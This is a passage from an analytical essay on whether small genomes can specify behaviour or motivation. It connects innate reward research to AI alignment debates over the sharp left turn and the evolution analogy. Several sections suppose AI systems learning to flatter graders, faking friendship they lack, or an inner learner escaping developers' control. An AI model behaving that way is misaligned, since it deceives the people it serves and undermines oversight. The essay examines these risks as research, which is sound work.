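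An inherited behaviour can outlast the weight values that produced it. In the experiment by Medvid and colleagues, a decay rate of 0.01, which removes 1 per cent of a weight at each update, worked well for many competent networks. Unless something else limits the decay, less than 1 per cent of the inherited value is left after 500 updates, not counting whatever activity has added. The networks could still balance the pole, possibly because uniform decay preserves the relative strengths of the connections. Comparing weights before and after training would therefore be a poor way to measure whether a behaviour survives, and testing the behaviour itself would be better.

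Under gradient descent, whether an innate behaviour survives should depend on how it affects the training error. If it increases the error, training will tend to weaken it. If it doesn't affect the error, nothing directly removes it, but training on other tasks may still disrupt it by changing shared weights. Nisioti and colleagues list this kind of forgetting among the known weaknesses of reinforcement learning.

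In a proper test, researchers would generate a network with some innate response, train it for a long time on a task that neither rewards nor punishes that response, and check at intervals whether the response remains. They would also teach a second network the same response through ordinary training, then put it through the same procedure. If the response lasted equally long in both, its origin in a small genome would make no difference to its durability.

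## Specifying motivation instead of behaviour

The compressed genomes described so far specify how a network classifies, moves or learns, while the experimenter supplies the goal. For example, the reward in Shuvaev and colleagues' BeamRider and HalfCheetah experiments lay outside the genome. The learning rule that Wang and colleagues evolved comes closest to an exception, because it includes a neuron whose signal speeds up or slows down learning. That neuron could in principle act as an inner reward, but a network can control how fast its connections change without preferring one outcome to another.

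None of these experiments uses a compressed genome to generate a reward circuit. The closest work is in an older line of research, where the outer loop optimizes the reward itself. The genomes there are small, but they list the reward's values or weights directly.

### Inheriting an evaluation network

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether simulated animals could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. They found that evolution and learning together produced surviving populations more successfully than either alone. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the experiment as closely as they could, but the original paper left out details such as the learning rates.

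Their agents live on a 100 by 100 grid with plants to eat, trees to hide in, walls and carnivores. Each agent has 28 inputs. Twenty-four give the proximity of six kinds of square in four directions, and the other four are the agent's health, its energy, whether it is in a tree, and a constant. An action network turns these inputs into two bits that select a direction to move. A separate evaluation network turns the same inputs into one number that rates how good the situation is. Both networks have a single layer, so the genome consists of 28 × 2 + 28 = 84 weights. Learning changes the action weights during life, but the evaluation weights stay fixed.

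After each move, the program calculates

*r* = *E*(*x*ₜ) − *E*(*x*ₜ₋₁),

where *E* is the evaluation and *x* the inputs. If *r* is positive, the last action becomes more likely in similar surroundings, and if it is negative, less likely.

A plant three squares away gives an input of 0.67, which rises to 0.83 at two squares. If that input has a positive evaluation weight, approaching the plant raises the evaluation and the agent learns to approach plants. Specifying this liking takes four weights, one for each direction, while a reflex that sets both digits of the action takes eight. But eating the plant removes it from view, which by itself would lower the evaluation, so the genome also needs a large enough positive weight on energy. Otherwise the agent will learn to approach plants and avoid eating them.

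Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran each condition 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps, and recorded how long the population lasted.

| Agents | Mean survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The ranking agrees with Ackley and Littman, but inheritance adds only about 6 per cent to the survival time of agents that learn. Agents that only learn inherit no evaluation network, yet they outlasted agents with fixed weights by 109 steps, so much of the benefit of learning did not depend on inherited goals. The combined agents also inherit their starting behaviour, so the 6 per cent gain may not come entirely from inherited motivation. Testing agents with inherited evaluation weights and random action weights would show how much the motivation contributes.

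The form of the controller mattered more. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced both networks with short lists of soft if–then rules, agents that learned but inherited nothing survived for 1,149 steps, longer than the neural agents that both evolved and learned.

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that an innate system for evaluating actions has to evolve along with the behaviours it evaluates. For example, an aversion to some danger is of little use to an animal that cannot yet move away from it. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, simulated the evolution of reward functions in a population with births and deaths. Each agent inherited a mutated copy of its parent's reward function and learned from it throughout life, and agents that kept up their energy lived longer and had more offspring. Positive rewards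 for food evolved. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) argues that a permanent objective chosen by the modeller directs behaviour and may not suit new conditions, which is a reason to let survival define success instead.

### Where the best reward departs from fitness

To find out which reward an animal should inherit, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, searched exhaustively instead of simulating evolution. They define the optimal reward function as

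*r*\* = arg max E[*F*(*h*)],

where the maximum is over the available reward functions. Here *h* is the whole life of an agent that learns from the reward function in a randomly chosen environment, and *F* is the fitness it achieves. Learning responds only to the reward, while the search compares rewards only by fitness.

In the first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners vary between lives. Eating relieves hunger for one step and adds one to fitness. Drinking does not add to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 per step. Each candidate reward function assigns a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best of the 3,240 candidates was as follows.

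| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

While hungry, the agent receives 0.04 less reward if it is also thirsty, although thirst itself does not count toward fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one had a penalty of this kind. With stronger penalties, avoiding thirst could become so rewarding that agents did not eat often enough.

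The thirst penalty helps because the agent learns slowly and has a short lifetime. If only eating brings reward, an agent that has just drunk must cross the grid and eat before it gets any sign that drinking was useful. The learning method that Singh and colleagues used would eventually find the best behaviour for a fitness-based reward, but the penalty provides useful feedback much sooner.

Part of the optimal reward seems to suit the learning algorithm rather than any need of the animal. A reward of 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because it has no negative values. The agent's estimates start near zero, so a small penalty at each hungry step soon makes familiar actions look worse than untried ones, and the agent explores more.

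The bottom row of the table is also odd because it gives a fed agent more reward when it is thirsty than when it is not. Singh and colleagues set these states aside because agents are rarely in them. For the same reason, selection has little effect on the states' reward values. If a change in the environment made such states common, agents might start to seek something that was never useful to their ancestors.

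The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. To get food, the agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made a half-open box less unpleasant than the usual hungry state, so agents learned to open boxes long before this could increase their fitness and could eat the food as soon as it appeared. Singh and colleagues compare this behaviour to play and curiosity.

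These rewards take little information to specify. Choosing one of 3,240 reward functions takes log₂ 3,240, or about 11.7 bits, and choosing one of 54,000 takes about 15.7 bits. Listing the behaviour directly for the food-and-water world would require an action for each of 144 situations (36 squares times four combinations of hunger and thirst). With six possible actions, that takes 144 × log₂ 6, or about 372 bits, and the list would suit only one arrangement of food and water.

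The comparison overstates the advantage of specifying motivation, because a compact rule could describe the actions more briefly than a list. The 11.7 bits also exclude the learning algorithm and the hunger and thirst signals, and Singh and colleagues chose the best learning and exploration rates for each reward function. Still, the example shows why it might be better for a small genome to specify what an agent seeks and let the agent learn how to get it.

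### Why learned concepts are hard to reward

In both lines of work, the experimenter supplies inputs that make the reward easy to specify. For example, an evaluation network with a labelled input for plants needs only a few weights to make plants attractive. But people also care about death, family and honesty, which no sense organ detects directly. In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that a genome cannot directly reward or punish thoughts about most such things.

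1. A child learns the concept of death from experience, and the neurons that come to represent it probably differ from one brain to another.
2. A hardwired circuit that made thoughts of death frightening would have to connect to those neurons, or recognize their activity in some other way.
3. The genome would therefore have to specify, in advance, a method for finding the concept in a brain that has not yet learned it. AI researchers face a similar problem if they want to reward a network for its beliefs about trees before it has learned what a tree is.
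4. Signals from the senses do arrive at predictable places. The genome could connect a simple detector for cute faces to cells from the retina, and have the detector trigger a reward.
5. Most human values must therefore develop indirectly, through learning guided by fairly simple innate circuits.

Turner considers whether concepts form in roughly the same relative positions in everyone. He objects that brain areas develop quite different functions in people born blind, who still care about other people. A circuit that looked for the concept of a person in its usual place would probably miss it in them.

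Turner concludes that at least one of three claims must be true: the genome finds learned concepts in a way that AI developers could copy, it finds them in a way they could not copy, or it cannot directly access most interesting mental events. He thinks the third is by far the most likely. He first gave less than a 4 per cent chance that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people. After a discussion with Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, he put the chance that the genome accesses several interesting mental events at about 8 per cent. He later lowered it to 3 per cent, partly because of Lehrman's objections to the idea of innate behaviour.

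Turner's argument does not depend on the genome being small. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes only 37 bits, by Zador's arithmetic, but the right 37 bits would be different in every brain, so even an enormous genome could not contain them.

How easily a genome can specify a motivation depends on how much recognition is innate. In Shuvaev and colleagues' digit network, the output neuron for a 7 has the same label in every copy before any further training. A genome that generates this network could also connect that neuron to a reward. So if a brain inherits the ability to recognize something, evolution can attach a motivation to it without searching through what the animal has learned. This might work for some faces, sounds and smells, but it is hard to see how it could work for debt or professional reputation.

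### The objection from heritability

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that a genome never has to read anything from an adult brain. Genetic variants change development, and those that lead to better behaviour spread. He added that nobody understands how genes build a hand or an immune system either, which is no reason to think they can't. Turner agreed that selection can make people behave as though they fear death, but doubted that it does so through a hardwired circuit that responds specifically to the thought of death.

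Miller also argued that human values are heritable, and that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to increase from childhood to adulthood. He thought Turner's view implied that heritability should instead decrease with age, since learning would have more time to overwhelm the initial genetic influence.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, finds the increase unsurprising. If people inherit somewhat different reward functions, each will gradually settle into activities and beliefs that suit them. A child whose temperament would make authoritarian ideas appealing may not have encountered any yet, but probably will by adulthood.

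A small model shows how this could work. Suppose that a person's attitude shifts each year by a fixed inherited amount plus an independent random amount, and that the random part has ten times the variance of the inherited part. Each person's inherited shifts add up in the same direction, so their variance grows with the square of the number of years, while the variance of the random shifts grows only in proportion to the number of years. Heritability, the share of variance that comes from genetic differences, is then 9 per cent after one year, 50 per cent after ten and 75 per cent after thirty.

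Byrnes's answer seems right but incomplete. Rising heritability is compatible with genes that influence only a reward function, so it can't show that the genome specifies values directly. It can't rule that out either. A fear that everyone inherited in exactly the same form would have no heritability, because people wouldn't differ in it.

### Imprinting and signals from the body

Another reply to Turner is that a genome can find a learned concept by using a rough substitute for it. Imprinting is the standard example. An innate circuit in a newly hatched bird may respond to any large object moving nearby, which in the wild is nearly always a parent. While that circuit directs the bird's attention, other circuits learn what the object looks like. The bird then follows its own parent and ignores other large moving objects. The innate detector can therefore be far simpler than the learned concept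 that replaces it.

Imprinting fails in the way this account would predict. A chick that meets a human or a glider at the critical time can become attached to it instead of its mother. Gottlieb's silenced ducklings came to prefer a chicken's call, another case in which a normal preference depended on a normal early environment.

Turner does not count imprinting as a counterexample, because the innate part responds to sights and sounds. He also asks what proxy could reliably detect something like being cheated. This is partly a disagreement about what "access" means. A genome need not specify where a learned concept is stored if it can set up a learning process that locates it, but this works only where some innate signal reliably accompanies the concept.

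Jan Kulveit, another AI alignment researcher, suggests that many such signals come from inside the body. Animals used chemical and nervous control systems to manage hunger, danger and reproduction long before they had large learning brains. As these brains evolved, they received signals from the older systems and learned to predict them. Thinking about a threatening person with a weapon can therefore trigger an old bodily fear response, even though no gene specifies what a weapon is.

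Turner acknowledged that he should have discussed this more, but asked for evidence that it gives the genome access to abstract concepts. He also doubted that bodily signals make it much easier to specify love for one's family. The proposal is more convincing for hunger or fear, which have obvious bodily states, than for values without them.

### Learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes has a more detailed theory of how innate signals could become linked to learned concepts. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up over 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. Its general layout is innate, but its detailed connections start out more or less random and become useful through learning. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits are mostly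 innate, and they trigger reflexes and supply rewards and other training signals.

On this theory, the steering subsystem needs its own senses because it cannot rely on categories the cortex has yet to learn. An essay in Asterisk gives the example of the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that quickly detects movement, faces and threats through largely innate circuits.

Byrnes proposes that circuits called Thought Assessors, themselves part of the learning subsystem, learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. In a simple version, an assessor receives signals *x*ᵢ from 1,000 neurons and adjusts each connection by

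Δ*w*ᵢ = *η*(*s* − *p*)*x*ᵢ,

where *s* is an innate signal, such as one for flinching, *p* is the assessor's prediction of it, and *η* is the learning rate. If neuron 412 has come to represent a dog that bites, it will often be active just before a flinch, and its connection will strengthen. Merely thinking of the dog can then activate the assessor and set off part of the fear response. The genome has to provide the flinch signal and the learning rule, but experience selects neuron 412.

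Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. According to Asterisk, he thinks circuits in the hypothalamus trigger it when an animal detects slight danger but is otherwise safe, as when a parent tickles a baby. An assessor that learns to predict this response could later respond to jokes and awkward conversations. The theory would also need hundreds or thousands of other assessors. Asterisk acknowledges that nobody has fully worked out their biology or algorithms.

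In songbirds, a reward can depend on something learned. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and then practises it. Its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory, though these responses largely stop when the bird sings to a potential mate. The bird might store the memorized song in a specialized, predictable place, which would make it much easier to base a reward on that song than on an arbitrary concept.

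Fear of death would be hard for an assessor to learn, because nobody can associate the thought of their own death with the experience of having died. The fear would have to generalise from pain, danger or the loss of other people. Byrnes doubts that humans have a hardwired fear of death.

### What cell types say about the cost of a drive

If the steering subsystem contains many specialized circuits, it should need many specialized kinds of neuron. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, makes this case using recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort cells by gene activity into thousands of types. Cell types are most diverse in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the much larger cortex and cerebellum mostly repeat a limited set.

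The preprint proposes that as the number of neurons grows, the number of cell types grows more slowly than the number of neurons in learning regions and faster in steering regions. For illustration, if the number of types grew as the 0.2 power of the number of neurons, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types, while with a power of 1.2 it would have about 16 times as many. A genome could therefore enlarge the cortex with little added information, by making more copies of existing cell types, but would need new instructions for each new innate function.

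Experiments also link particular cells to particular drives. Stimulating certain groups of neurons in rodents can produce thirst, itch, nausea or a state like social isolation. But the deep regions also control breathing, swallowing and many other fixed actions, and swallowing alone requires dozens of muscles to act in sequence and in coordination with breathing. The number of cell types in these regions is therefore not a count of motivations. The preprint credits Byrnes with inspiring its division of the brain, so it applies his theory to new data rather than arriving at it independently.

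The competing accounts imply different genetic costs for a new drive.

| Account | What the genome has to add |
|---|---|
| Turner | A simple detector if the trigger is sensory; no direct circuit is feasible for most learned concepts |
| Innate substitutes | A rough detector and a period of learning, however complicated the final concept |
| Kulveit | Little, if the drive can reuse an existing bodily signal |
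| Byrnes and the preprint | Specialized circuits, and often new cell types, but no more for a larger cortex |
| Miller | Whatever development requires, with no general limit based on where concepts form |

Byrnes guesses that describing all the innate human reward circuits would take perhaps thousands of lines of informal computer code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants. A rough calculation suggests that a genome has room for far more than a few drives. Suppose there are 5,000 cell types, each connecting to 20 others. Each connection takes about 12 bits to identify the partner and perhaps another 8 to give the strength, so the whole list needs 5,000 × 20 × 20 = 2 million bits, or about 0.2 per cent of a genome of 10⁹ bits.

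The estimate leaves out how cells acquire their types and reach their places, which could take much more information. Even so, a genome too small to list the cortex's connections could still specify more than a few crude motivations, because a small steering subsystem could contain a great deal of inherited detail.

### Splitting one genome between behaviour and reward

An experiment could directly compare using a small genome to specify behaviour with using it to specify motivation. Each simulated animal would have a genome of 600 parameters, stored at eight bits each and divided between two g-networks. One would generate the starting weights of a policy network, which chooses actions. The other would generate a fixed evaluation network, which provides the only reward for learning during life. Different populations would use 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the genome for the evaluation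 network. The outer loop would use mutation and selection for survival, so nothing learned during life could pass directly into the genome.

After evolution, the experimenter would either reverse the effects of the movement commands or make the familiar food poisonous. The first change would make the inherited actions wrong but leave the inherited preferences useful. The second would make a preference for that food harmful. The experimenter would score the animals immediately after each change and at intervals during learning, to measure how much they rely on inherited actions and how quickly their inherited rewards can correct those actions. To check that any recovery comes from the reward, the experimenter would repeat the test with learning switched off, and again with the evaluation weights shuffled.

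A further version could test Turner's argument. Survival would depend on avoiding individuals that have stolen food before. These thieves would look like the rest, so an animal could recognize them only from learned memory. The evaluation network would receive signals from the policy network's hidden neurons, where that memory forms. These neurons would start every life with the same random weights in half the populations, and with new random weights each life in the other half.

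If an aversion to thieves evolved only where the starting weights stayed the same, the genome would probably be relying on thieves being represented in a predictable part of the network. The experimenter could then let some connections to the evaluation network learn to predict an innate signal, such as a sudden loss of food. If the aversion now evolved even with new starting weights in every life, an inherited signal and a learning rule would be enough to find the network's representation of thieves.

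## Comparison with training every weight by gradient descent

To make an animal value something, a genome must set this up before the animal has learned what the thing is. Gradient descent does not have this limitation when training an artificial network, because it can change any weight at any time, wherever in the network a concept has formed. Both sides of the alignment dispute accept this difference but disagree about what it implies.

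### Evolution as a warning

Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet few people try to have as many as possible, and many use contraception. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would destroy humanity, take this as evidence that a system optimized hard for one thing can end up wanting other things. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", when AI systems start to work well far outside their training conditions but their alignment fails to carry over.

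The alignment researcher Quintin Pope rejects the inference about values in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can.) He also rejects the inference about sudden jumps in ability in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023).

Pope argues that evolution never adjusts a grown brain. It changes genes, which set up a learning process and the circuits that supply its rewards. The brain then learns for decades, and evolution does not correct it when it learns something that lowers fitness. A person who grows up in a modern city is therefore a new training run, not a system that evolution trained on the savannah and then released somewhere new. The learning process is the same but the data are different, so we should expect different values. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts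 the network that people will use.

Pope argues that developers would repeat evolution's failure by the same route only if they built an inner learner whose goal did not include human values, gave it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised.

Pope's rough estimate of "billions" assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, which he considers conservative. Over a 20-year generation, that is about 1.2 billion updates, while evolution changes the gene pool once. In most species, everything an animal has learned is lost when it dies. Humans pass on some of what they learn through culture, and even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture still gains over 100,000 updates in the time evolution takes to make one.

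Pope uses this to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. Brains had been learning a huge amount and losing it, until culture let them keep some. AI training has no comparable body of lost learning to recover, because nobody uses a billion times more computation on an inner loop than on the outer one and then deletes the result. One experimental two-level method that he cites used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner loop, and later work got about the same performance with almost no inner-loop computation.

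The estimate does not measure how much of a person's values comes from learning, because a billion updates can all serve goals set by a small inherited circuit. Singh and colleagues' simulated animals learned for 75,000 steps, but a reward function that takes 11.7 bits to choose determined what they learned to seek.

### How much one example can show

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, finds Pope's conditions far too strict. He argues that an inner learner could arise unintentionally and would need only enough of an advantage to escape the outer process's control, not a billionfold one. Pope replies that his conditions cover only failures with the same cause as evolution's, and that AI could still go wrong in other ways.

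Mowshowitz also argues that Pope's idea of a fresh training run gives little reassurance if values depend so heavily on each run's data and conditions, since developers keep changing both.

Their main disagreement is about evidence. Suppose that humans had gained their abilities slowly over millions of years and consciously pursued reproductive fitness. Mowshowitz thinks everyone would take this as a good sign for AI, so the opposite observation must count as a bad one. Pope's reply puts the issue in terms of probability. If *G* is the hypothesis that optimization processes in general tend to produce sharp left turns, then

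P(*G* | jump) / P(not *G* | jump) = [P(jump | *G*) / P(jump | not *G*)] × [P(*G*) / P(not *G*)].

The human jump supports *G* only to the extent that it would have been less likely without *G*. Pope thinks it was nearly certain either way, because culture explains it. Someone who starts out 50 per cent confident in *G* and thinks *G* would have made the jump certain should become 51 per cent confident if the jump was 95 per cent likely without *G*, and 67 per cent confident if it was only 50 per cent likely.

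Mowshowitz is therefore right that the human case is evidence, unless the jump was exactly as likely without *G*. Whether it is more than weak evidence depends on how well Pope has explained the jump.

Jan Kulveit doubts that anyone can explain it yet. He points out that animals already pass information to their young outside the genome, through hormones before birth, symbiotic microbes, imitation, and changes to their surroundings such as beaver dams. If passing on what one has learned is so useful, and evolution had already found so many ways to do it, humans should not have had so much left to gain from it. He suggests that the decisive event may have been culture, because ideas spreading from brain to brain began a second evolutionary search, much faster than the genetic one.

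One reader replied that these channels are far weaker than speech, and that a dam doesn't contain instructions for building another. This seems fair for most of the channels, although a songbird that copies an older bird's song inherits something learned. Kulveit's objection makes Pope's explanation less certain but doesn't establish an alternative. It also shows that one generation can shape the values of the next through channels other than the genome.

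### Which part of AI training corresponds to a genome

Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He compares the genome to the code that trains a network, a person's lifetime to the training run, and the adult to the trained network. Evolution then corresponds, at most, to researchers trying a handful of settings for the code.

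Byrnes still sees a warning in the human case, which he illustrates with a story that leaves out evolution. A designer called Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago. She wants each one to have high reproductive fitness, so she gives them a learning algorithm and sensible drives, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to injury. She tests them in Africa, finds they behave as she hoped, and leaves. When she returns today, they are drinking Coca-Cola, exploring imaginary landscapes in video games, and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them.

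Ev's drives have not changed, but people have used their ability to learn and invent to create options that she never tested. Many of these satisfy the drives more directly than anything in the original environment did. A programmer who writes a reward function for an AI system that can invent things is in a similar position. This version already assumes that the designer supplied only a learning process and its rewards, so Pope's main objection does not defeat it.

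The story shows that a designer could be surprised, but it doesn't show that she would be disappointed. Byrnes acknowledges that Ev is fictional, so nobody can settle whether she would mind. He also thinks it matters that programmers can supervise their systems, whereas Ev left hers alone for 100,000 years. He is still mostly pessimistic, because he expects that AI systems will eventually keep discovering things without people following each step.

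Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* instead compares gradient descent to evolution. Buckman observes that an artificial network has separate phases of training and use, while a person does not. Under this comparison, the weights correspond to the genome, and the nearest thing to a lifetime is in-context learning, in which a large language model (a network trained to predict text) learns from the text it is given without any change to its weights.

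This would bring back the two levels that Pope thinks AI training lacks. A reader of Pope's essay suggested that current models nearly meet his conditions, since they write out very long chains of reasoning on hard problems. Another replied that training can reward or penalize the reasoning itself, whereas evolution cannot write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. Unlike a newborn, the model also begins each problem with what it already knows about human values.

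The weights of a language model would make a very large genome. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each. That is roughly a thousand times the capacity of human DNA, for a network with far fewer connections than a brain. Compared with the small-genome models, this is a direct encoding with a compression ratio of 1, so even if gradient descent does correspond to evolution, there is no genomic bottleneck.

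According to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, training a model is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. A breeder, like a developer, chooses the conditions and decides which behaviour to reward. For example, people bred dogs partly to get on with humans, and most breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked. On this view, dogs should be judged by the traits their breeders selected for, not by whether they maximize their reproductive fitness.

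The analogy with dog breeding corrects one weakness in the argument from evolution, since evolution has no counterpart to a developer who can see a bad result and change the objective. It is less informative about the effect of training every weight. Breeders select among genomes, so whatever made dogs friendly had to pass through a small genome, as human values did. Affection for people might have been the most compact way for a genome to produce a well-behaved dog, and a network with billions of adjustable weights may not need anything so compact. The essay also acknowledges that a superintelligent dog might not be safe, because it might prefer to replace us with better owners.

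### Could human values fit in the genome?

The experiments with small genomes weaken the argument that people must learn most of their values because the genome has too few bits to describe what an adult cares about. Shuvaev and colleagues' best digit genome takes about 15,800 bits at eight bits per parameter, and its network classifies 94 per cent of digits correctly before any training of its own. One hundredth of a genome of 10⁹ bits could hold more than 600 descriptions of that length.

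A small genome could therefore still carry a good deal of inherited content, and a value with a regular structure might need very little space. Looking after infants, for example, could depend on a few cues that are the same everywhere, so counting bits doesn't rule out that it is inherited. The detailed etiquette of a royal court is closer to the random labels that no short genome can store, so it is implausible that anyone inherits it.

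These results do not show that human values are mostly innate. The image genomes install recognition, and the experimenter gives every input and output a fixed label. Turner's argument is about how a genome could access a concept that the brain has not yet learned, and it would apply to a genome of any size. Pope's argument doesn't depend on genome size either. He argues that evolution stops adjusting the brain once learning begins, so a person could inherit detailed drives and still be a new training run.

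### Simple solutions and precise ones

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use the bottleneck to argue for pessimism. Like Pope, they distinguish optimizing a genome from optimizing a network, but they emphasize how much information each process can take in. About 750 megabytes of DNA had to specify a whole brain, and natural selection could incorporate only a handful of bits per generation, while gradient descent calculates an adjustment to every parameter from each batch of text.

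Our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends. A genome could not hold a complete guide to faking friendship, so genes that made people real friends were a simple way to get the same result. Yudkowsky and Soares explain honesty similarly, arguing that people had to look honest long before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe. They argue that gradient descent also favours simple solutions, but much more weakly, and that it can store an enormous number of separate conversational patterns in a network's weights. A network might therefore learn to behave like a friend in every situation that training covers without being one.

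The genomic bottleneck could make an animal more honest by limiting how many exceptions its genome can specify. Suppose an animal meets 1,000 kinds of situation, and lying would benefit it in 50 of them that follow no pattern. Specifying which 50 takes about 282 bits. A genome with 30 bits to spare could list only three, so the animal would be honest in every other situation, including 47 where lying would benefit it. A network with billions of weights could store all 50.

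If bottlenecks work like this, the precision of gradient descent partly supports Pope's optimism and partly weakens it. Developers can correct a network in more detail than evolution could correct a brain, but the network also fits the training signal's mistakes in more detail. For example, if the people who grade a model's answers prefer flattery in 50 kinds of conversation, the model can learn to flatter in those 50. It has no such exceptions to learn if the graders never reward flattery, so the harm depends on errors in the signal as well as on the capacity to fit them.

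The experiments only modestly support the idea that a bottleneck improves generalization. The finding that compressed HalfCheetah networks produce normal gaits rests on a handful of runs, and the transfer results were mixed. Early stopping also protected Barabási and colleagues' directly encoded networks from overfitting nearly as well as compression did.

Large networks trained directly by gradient descent also often generalize well, so a network with room to memorize exceptions will not necessarily do so. The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how complicated its solution is.

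The argument about friendship also assumes that real friendship is simpler than the alternatives, but what counts as simple depends on the decoder. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that empathy was an easy shortcut for natural selection because people have the same kind of brain. A person can model someone else's pain with the machinery that handles their own. An AI system does not start with a humanlike brain to reuse in this way.

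The genomic bottleneck only partly explains kindness. Lions also develop from a compact genome, yet they routinely kill the cubs of other males, as Yudkowsky and Soares note. A short genome favours kindness only if kindness takes little information to specify, given how development works. Training on human text might give a language model some machinery for representing human feelings, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model could predict what people say without sharing their feelings, just as a person can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

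An experiment could test the effect of the bottleneck without measuring friendship. Researchers would deliberately add mistakes to a reward, some following a simple rule and others random, then compare networks grown from genomes of several sizes with networks trained directly. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about capacity, the networks grown from smaller genomes should not learn the random mistakes. They might still learn the systematic ones, which would be a worry if human graders make the same errors repeatedly.

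### A bottleneck without natural selection

Shuvaev and colleagues' outer loop uses gradient descent, as ordinary training does. This makes their algorithm a poor imitation of evolution but helps with this comparison, because the size of the genome changes while the search method stays similar.

| | Human evolution | Genomic-bottleneck algorithm | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the optimizer adjusts | Genes that guide development | Parameters of the g-networks | Every weight of the final network |
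| Method of search | Mutation and selection | Gradient descent | Gradient descent |
| Feedback | A handful of bits per generation | Over 100,000 target weights per cycle, for digits | An adjustment for every weight at each step |
| Who sets the objective | Nobody | The experimenter | The developer |

The bottleneck could explain a difference between the last two columns, but some controls are missing, such as a g-network large enough to copy every weight. Mutation and selection can't explain it, since neither method uses them. A result from the genomic-bottleneck algorithm also cannot show what evolution would have found with a genome of the same size.

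The search method itself may matter. Selection among random variants follows the gradient on average under simplifying assumptions, including a fixed measure of fitness and very small mutations, but real populations do not meet these assumptions. According to a comment on *Selection for selectability*, even two families of evolutionary algorithm, evolution strategies and genetic algorithms, behave completely differently. The comment cites a 2018 paper by Joel Lehman and colleagues on how evolution strategies do more than estimate a gradient.

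One reason is that an evolution strategy scores a whole cloud of slightly altered networks. For a single weight with random changes of standard deviation *σ*, the average loss of the cloud is approximately

*L* + ½*σ*²*c*,

where *L* is the loss at the centre and *c* is the curvature there. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0 and a curvature of 100, and another has a loss of 0.1 and a curvature of 1. With *σ* = 0.1, the cloud averages 0.5 around the first and 0.105 around the second. Gradient descent will happily stay at the first solution once it gets there, but an evolution strategy that samples both will prefer the second, which tolerates small changes. Mutation can therefore favour robust solutions even when the genome lists every weight.

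Clune and colleagues evolved both compact and direct genomes for simulated robots by mutation and selection, and the compact ones produced more coordinated gaits. This is some evidence that the bias toward regular solutions does not require gradient descent, at least when the decoder is a CPPN and the task suits it.

Researchers would need four versions of one experiment to separate the two influences, with a compact and a direct genome each optimized once by gradient descent and once by mutation. None of the experiments here does this on a single task. All four versions would still leave out the feature Pope considers most important, unless the networks then learned for a long time from an inherited reward.

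### Changing a language model with very few parameters

Developers do not always adjust every weight. After pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict a vast quantity of text, they usually train it further on a narrower task, which is called fine-tuning. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps each pretrained weight matrix *W* fixed and learns a small correction:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

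If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 1, the lowest setting, *B* is a single column and *A* a single row, so the correction takes 8,192 numbers. These numbers are an indirect encoding of a change to the network, with a compression ratio of 2,048.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a version of the language model Qwen2.5 with about eight billion parameters. They trained only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes at 16 bits each. The model reached 91 per cent on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

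Dividing eight billion by 13 gives a compression ratio of about 600 million, some 1,500 times the 400,000-fold compression that Koulakov attributes to the genome. But pretraining had already put English and arithmetic into the fixed weights. The 13 numbers total 208 bits, clearly too few to contain that knowledge, and only changed how the model used it. A random network trained only with the same correction would almost certainly solve nothing.

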